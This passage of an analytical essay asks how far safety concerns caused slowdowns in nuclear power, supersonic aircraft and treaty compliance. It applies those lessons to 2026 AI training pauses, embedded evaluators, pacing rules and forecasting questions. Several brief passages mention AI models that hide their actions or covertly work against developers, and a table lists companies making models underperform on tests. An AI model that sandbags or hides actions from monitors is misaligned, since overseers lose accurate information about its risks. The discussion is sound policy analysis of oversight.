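Regulators and engineers had their own safety concerns, so the existence of safety rules doesn't prove that protesters influenced them. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The technology was similar in all four countries, but their political systems differed in how open they were to new demands and how well governments could carry out their policies. France's government was closed to opponents and strong enough to keep building. Sweden's was open and strong, so protest could change its policy. The weaker governments of the United States and West Germany could neither push their nuclear programmes through nor replace them, and opponents used courts and licensing hearings to delay them.

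Kitschelt's comparison shows how protest could matter more in one country than in another, but it includes only one country for each combination of openness and strength. France had little oil or gas of its own and a single state-owned utility, so it might have built more reactors than the other countries even with a more open government. James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) compared France, Sweden and the United States and gave more weight to conflicts among officials and politicians than to antinuclear movements.

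Statistical studies within the United States cover more cases. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs because regulators could not settle certain disputes. Benson compared states and found that nuclear plants cost about 21% more where state policy was one standard deviation more liberal, while coal plants showed no clear difference. Benson considers this suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs.

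But the estimate for coal is too imprecise to show that coal plants differed from nuclear plants. Its 95% interval runs from about 16% cheaper to 27% more expensive, which includes the figure for nuclear plants. Benson also had no direct measure of opposition to each plant. The closest measure of organised advocacy, the number of registered environmental groups in a state, had no detectable effect on nuclear costs. So the study can't establish whether campaigners raised costs or reactors cost more to build in liberal states for other reasons.

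Official reasons don't always show why a slowdown happened. California banned most new reactors in the 1970s, when federal law barred states from regulating nuclear safety. Legislators therefore justified the ban by the uncertain cost of storing used fuel. A researcher who relied on the wording would classify the ban as economic, although the campaign behind it was largely about safety. Benson notes that few new reactors were likely in California by then anyway. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* reports that Wisconsin regulators refused to approve the Tyrone 2 reactor because of both weak demand and public opposition. Nobody can say which reason stopped it without knowing whether either would have been enough on its own.

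The number of operating reactors can be a misleading measure of how the 1986 Chernobyl disaster affected nuclear power, because reactors take years to build. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that growth in this number fell sharply after the accident, particularly in democracies. It also found that donations from fossil fuel companies to members of the US Congress became associated with anti-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, so commercial interests may have taken advantage of public fear. But the US fleet stopped growing mainly because utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, and it still gained 11 operable reactors between the end of 1986 and the end of 1990. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction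 delays in democracies, which could have slowed growth sooner than lost orders would.

### The supersonic airliner that Congress cancelled

In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which Boeing would build to compete with the British-French Concorde. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51–46 to stop funding it, days after a similar vote in the House, and the project ended.

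The environmental and economic cases against the supersonic plane were both strong. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. Campaigners organised against the booms from 1967, and scientists later warned that a fleet of such planes might damage the ozone layer. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy, and the government needed about 300 sales to recover its investment.

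Concorde shows roughly what might have happened if Congress had kept funding Boeing's supersonic airliner. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis, so expensive fuel can't have been their original reason. Boeing's plane would have been larger and faster, but its commercial prospects were probably poor too.

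That doesn't mean economics caused the cancellation, because Congress had to decide in 1971, before anyone knew how Concorde would sell. The environmental campaign was a but-for cause if, without it, at least three of the 51 senators who voted against funding would have voted for the money. The same test applies to the economic objections, and each could easily have changed three votes. In May the House tried to revive the project, but Boeing wanted much more money to restart it, and the Senate refused by 58–37. The environmental arguments had hardly changed in two months, so the higher price probably explains some of the wider margin, although some senators may have been unwilling to reopen the question.

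Noise also hurt the plane's finances. An airliner that can't fly supersonically over land saves little time between New York and Los Angeles, so airlines would buy fewer. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. As with reactors, the plane's economics looked poor partly because of the cost of protecting the public.

### Treaties that ask for little

Governments can also appear to show restraint when they are only doing what suits them. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries usually keep their treaty promises, and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that compliance may be high because treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires countries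 to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give countries more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

Compliance is a poor measure of what a treaty achieves. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant and would cut this to 70 without any treaty. If a treaty limits emissions to 80 units, the country will comply fully, but the treaty will have no effect. If the treaty instead sets the limit at 50 and the country gets down only to 55, the country has broken its promise, but the treaty has prevented 15 units of pollution.

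James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) tested this idea on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They studied the emissions of 61 countries between 1986 and 1989. The protocol came into force only in 1989, and its first requirement was to return to 1986 levels, but many countries had already cut much further. Richer and politically freer countries cut more, which is what Murdoch and Sandler expected if each country was acting in its own interest. They concluded that the early protocol might have been more symbolic than cooperative.

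The test has several weaknesses. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, so richer countries would be expected to cut more even if the treaty caused every cut. Companies could also have acted early because they expected the limits to tighten. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The decision could have been prompted by the protocol, which governments had signed six months earlier, or by a major scientific report on ozone loss published only days before the announcement.

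The period also ends before the treaty became demanding. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and they later brought the date forward for rich countries. Scott Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, argued that the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members gave those countries a reason to join and discouraged producers from moving to them. Murdoch and Sandler's result is good evidence that the earliest promises were shallow, but it can't show that the whole treaty made no difference.

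Economists and political scientists have had a similar argument about whether committing to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments changes what countries do. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that signed the commitment imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005) argued that most of the difference came from which countries chose to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed and still found an effect. The estimated effect depended on how well researchers could find countries that were alike in everything except whether they had signed.

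### Research on movements and advocacy

Researchers who study campaigns face the same selection problem, because movements grow when the public is already worried and politicians are already sympathetic. Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed studies of how parties, interest groups and movements affect policy, and found a statistically significant effect only about half the time. Marco Giugni (2004), in *Social Protest and Policy Change*, followed environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland over several decades. Protest rarely changed policy by itself, but had more effect when public opinion and powerful allies supported it. In those cases, protest, public opinion and allies might each have been necessary without being sufficient.

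Chance can sometimes help separate a protest's effects from those of the conditions that produced it. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain, which had no obvious connection with local politics, kept people away in some counties. Places with dry weather had larger rallies and, the next year, more Republican votes. This is strong evidence that protest can have an effect, but the method needs hundreds of rallies, so it can't be applied to a campaign aimed at one chief executive.

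Evaluators of a single campaign usually have to rely on process tracing. Michael Quinn Patton (2008) described an evaluation of a campaign to persuade the US Supreme Court to abolish the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, which the Court did in 2005. The evaluators interviewed people involved, studied the legal arguments and considered other explanations for the ruling. They concluded that the campaign had contributed significantly to it. This is a weaker claim than saying that the Court would have ruled differently without the campaign, and it did not require confirmation from any of the justices.

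Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, doubted that funders could measure the effect of most individual campaigns, because politics is too unpredictable and opponents adapt to whatever worked last time. They recommended judging advocates' skill and reputation over many years instead. That may be sensible for choosing whom to fund, but it doesn't help explain why a particular company delayed a training run.

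### What the older cases settled, and where AI differs

The clearest evidence came from dates. Reactor orders began falling before Three Mile Island, and Pan Am and TWA gave up on Concorde before the oil crisis, so neither event was the cause. Comparisons were less conclusive. Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants showed that nuclear power had problems of its own, but not how many of them came from safety rules. Concorde's poor sales showed that supersonic airliners were hard to sell, but they didn't explain why senators voted as they did. Detailed cost accounts traced some spending directly to safety, though researchers still had to decide how to classify features such as a thicker wall. No method produced an agreed percentage for safety's share of any of these slowdowns.

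Analysts of AI slowdowns will often find dates harder to use. Utilities announced reactor orders publicly and took years to build the reactors, so the four-year gap between the fall in orders and the accident was easy to see. AI companies make comparable decisions privately and within weeks, so even the exact day of a decision can matter, as in the summer of 2026.

The economic conditions for AI are also different. Utilities cancelled reactors when growth in electricity demand had slowed, which gave them an obvious reason to stop. In 2026, demand for AI was growing faster than suppliers could meet it, so a company that held back had more to lose, and weak demand is a less likely explanation for a slowdown. Utilities could also burn coal instead of building reactors, and airlines could keep flying ordinary jets. A frontier AI company that stops improving its models has no such substitute,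 and its customers can turn to a rival.

Reactor builders needed licences and Boeing needed money from Congress, so their cases left more public records than the AI pauses of 2026, most of which were voluntary. CFCs are a closer match because a few large companies made most of them, and DuPont, like Anthropic, announced a limit on its own business while governments were still discussing stricter rules. But DuPont could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, and it had promised to leave the market for good, whereas Anthropic planned to start its next training run in January.

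## Records that would show the cause of a slowdown

An AI company that wants outsiders to believe its reasons for a delay can make some records before it slows down and deposit them with a third party.

### Schedules and decision papers

A training schedule shows when a run would have started if nothing had gone wrong. It should list the delivery dates for chips and power, and the company should update it whenever a date changes. Company B from the invented cases might have planned in December to start in March, then moved the start to May in its January update because the chips were late. Comparing the actual start with the January update would show that the security report added no delay.

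A company could exaggerate its restraint by lodging an unrealistically early date and then "postponing" the run to the date it had expected all along. Comparing planned and actual start dates for its earlier runs helps to check for this. If its last five runs started three weeks late on average, a start nine weeks late suggests about six weeks of unusual delay. A company that wants to keep its schedule secret can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can later check against the schedule but can't use to reconstruct it. The company could still hash several schedules and reveal only the most flattering one, so an outsider should hold a single numbered series of hashes for each run.

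A decision paper records what managers knew at the time, which options they considered and why they chose one. The most useful entries would state what the managers would do if the safety concern disappeared, or if they had the chips they needed. Managers can write such papers for show, or decide in conversation and write the paper later. Lawyers may also edit them for fear of antitrust suits. Asking the security and supply teams to file separate estimates before the managers meet would make a false account harder to write.

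Private documents can differ from public ones even when neither is false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

### Compute accounts

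Distinguishing a safety-motivated slowdown from one caused by a shortage requires knowing how a company divides its compute. The company could keep records of how much it uses for capability research, safety research and customers. These records should be weekly, because annual totals could hide a two-month pause.

Companies can easily move compute between uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan also notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI. Because that amount is fixed, its share of the total shrinks as the company's compute grows. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the share would fall to about 4% after two years.

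The easiest way to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that most research will be a mix of the two. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that mislabeled capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

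### Conditions for resuming

A company can state in advance what must happen before it restarts training. If delayed chips then arrive before the safety work is finished, outsiders can check whether the company keeps training paused, as Company B's managers would have done if they were sincere.

A company can say it has met a vague condition whenever that suits it. In September OpenAI promised to resume when it was "confident" in its safeguards, which left the judgement to OpenAI. A better condition names a test, a passing score and an outside judge, and the company should log any later change to it. Otherwise the company could relax the condition when its chips arrive. Restarting is already disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, listed how quickly to resume training after partial fixes among the decisions for which OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer.

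### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, help assess how companies train models, and check that companies keep their commitments. With employee-like access, they could also see decisions as managers make them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Similarly, evaluators who arrive after a pause see only the records that the company kept.

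By late 2026, Anthropic had given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI had. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that the six had company equipment and workspace. Bot Mutiny lists training compute and staff numbers, which would both help to date a slowdown, among the internal data that METR reviewed. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. When Anthropic redacts evidence, METR may disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

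OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside groups. Each has a narrow task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
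- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the programme was much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion even about the models.

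None of these published assignments covers why a company delayed or resumed training. The rules on interviews would also make motives hard to report, because evaluators learn about motives largely from conversations, whereas they can often verify actions from computer logs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

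Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. They could test a developer's stated motive for a slowdown in the same way. For example, if the developer claimed "This run would have started on 1 June without the security problem", evaluators could check that against schedules, deliveries and staff assignments.

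Outside reviewers would still need enough independence to publish an unwelcome answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR did publish an estimate that Anthropic was progressing faster than the company had estimated, which suggests some independence, but Anthropic can still end METR's access, and that is a serious weakness.

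### What each pacing rule requires

Laws or agreements on pacing would need some of the same records. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules and lists what a regulator would have to observe under each. The last column of the table below gives possible ways to cheat, several of which the AI Futures Project discusses.

| Rule | What a regulator must observe | How a company might cheat |
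|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its compute; its published safety research | Buy AI-generated training data from another company |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Generate training data in advance |
| Pause, with safety research continuing | That capability research has stopped and safety compute does safety research | Label capability research as safety research |
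| Only older models may help with capability research | Which model the researchers use | Describe a new model's research work as testing |
| More compute for safety, taken from customers | How the company classifies its compute; its published safety research | Relabel existing work |
| Cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Make models underperform on tests, or put pressure on assessors |

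Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. The answer depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety, and the company has 30 months in total. No policy can therefore keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes.

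Under one policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that outsiders can measure the risk, and that compute keeps growing under any rule.

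Gan's results also show that a slowdown would be easier to explain under fixed compute shares than under a risk cap. Fixed shares cause a delay that an analyst can calculate in advance, so a longer delay would suggest another cause, such as late chips. Under a risk cap, the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In the scenario, it is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 at half that level and 52 at a quarter. A long delay could therefore mean either that safety research was going badly or that chips were late.

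### How long an agreement can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause agreed by two rival countries. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to overtake the leader. After two years it would need only 5.74, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner:

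Detections needed per month = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond

The 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. The required rate rises from 0.032 a month at the start to 0.067 after two years. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because monitoring would then cost more than the country gains from the agreement. The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months. If the countries also match and verify each other's safety research, cooperation can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

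Gan chose the countries' gains and costs for illustration, and assumed that inspectors never report a false finding and that others always have 12 months in which they could catch the leader cheating. If that period shrinks too, cooperation may last only 12.4 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could also make verification harder.

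A chip shortage could make such an agreement look stronger than it is. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. By the same logic, a shortage that slowed compute growth would help the agreement last, but the agreement might fail soon after supplies recovered.

### Limits that change nothing

A company can obey a limit without slowing down if it could not have reached the limit anyway, just as countries can comply fully with a treaty that requires little change from them. In Gan's scenario for the risk cap, a company developing at full speed doesn't exceed the cap until month 13.1 of 18, so its compliance until then would not be evidence of restraint.

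Suppose a company promises to improve its models by no more than 20 ECI points a year, but its chips allow only 16 in the first year. The promise may still be worth making, but it doesn't cause that year's slow progress. If new chips then make 26 points possible and the company stays at 20, the promise slows its progress by 6 points a year.

An analyst can check whether a limit binds by comparing it with plans the company filed before anyone negotiated the limit, or with the company's compute accounts. Gan's paper on compute allocation reports that, in one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A rule reserving 70% for customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would clearly bind that company. Stopping exactly at a limit is weaker evidence, because a company may have proposed a limit that matched its own forecast.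 The evidence is stronger if the company has spare chips and would use them for capability research if the limit were removed.

### Wording a forecasting question

A poor resolution rule might read:

> Resolves Yes if credible media report that a leading AI company has slowed development because of safety concerns before 2028.

This doesn't define "leading" or "slowed", and it lets a company's press release settle the cause. A better rule would measure the delay that safety added:

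This forecasting question resolves Yes if concern about harm that a model could cause delays the start of its training run at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or SpaceXAI by at least 30 days, and the run starts before 2028. The company must expect the model to be its most capable. The delay is counted from the scheduled start or from the day everything else the run needed was ready, whichever is later. The schedule used is the last one lodged with an outsider before the company recorded the concern. If the company itself later postponed a delivery, the original delivery date applies. An outside evaluator must confirm the dates and that the company would have started the run without the concern. If none can do so by 30 June 2028, the question is cancelled.

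Suppose Company E has filed a schedule that sets the start of a training run for 1 June 2027. In April, its testers find that its newest model hides some of its actions, and the company announces that it won't start the run until its monitoring passes a named test. In May, a supplier warns that a third of the chips will be late. The chips are ready on 20 July, the monitoring passes on 10 August, and the run starts on 12 August.

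Under the poor rule, the question probably resolves Yes because newspapers reported a safety pause and the run started 72 days late, though someone who had read about the chips could reasonably object. Under the better rule, safety accounts for the 23 days from 20 July to 12 August, so the answer is No. If the chips had been ready on 10 July, the count would be 33 days and the answer would be Yes. The answer would also be Yes if the pause had led Company E to tell the supplier to serve other customers first, since all 72 days would then count.

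The 30-day threshold is arbitrary, and a 23-day delay is still a slowdown. The better rule also applies the but-for test, so it doesn't attribute the weeks before 20 July to safety. Its main practical weakness is that it needs records companies don't normally share, and the question would be cancelled without them. A forecaster who needs a definite answer could ask whether a company will announce a delay of at least 30 days and cite safety. That is much easier to check, but it only covers the company's stated reason, and the question's title should make that clear.
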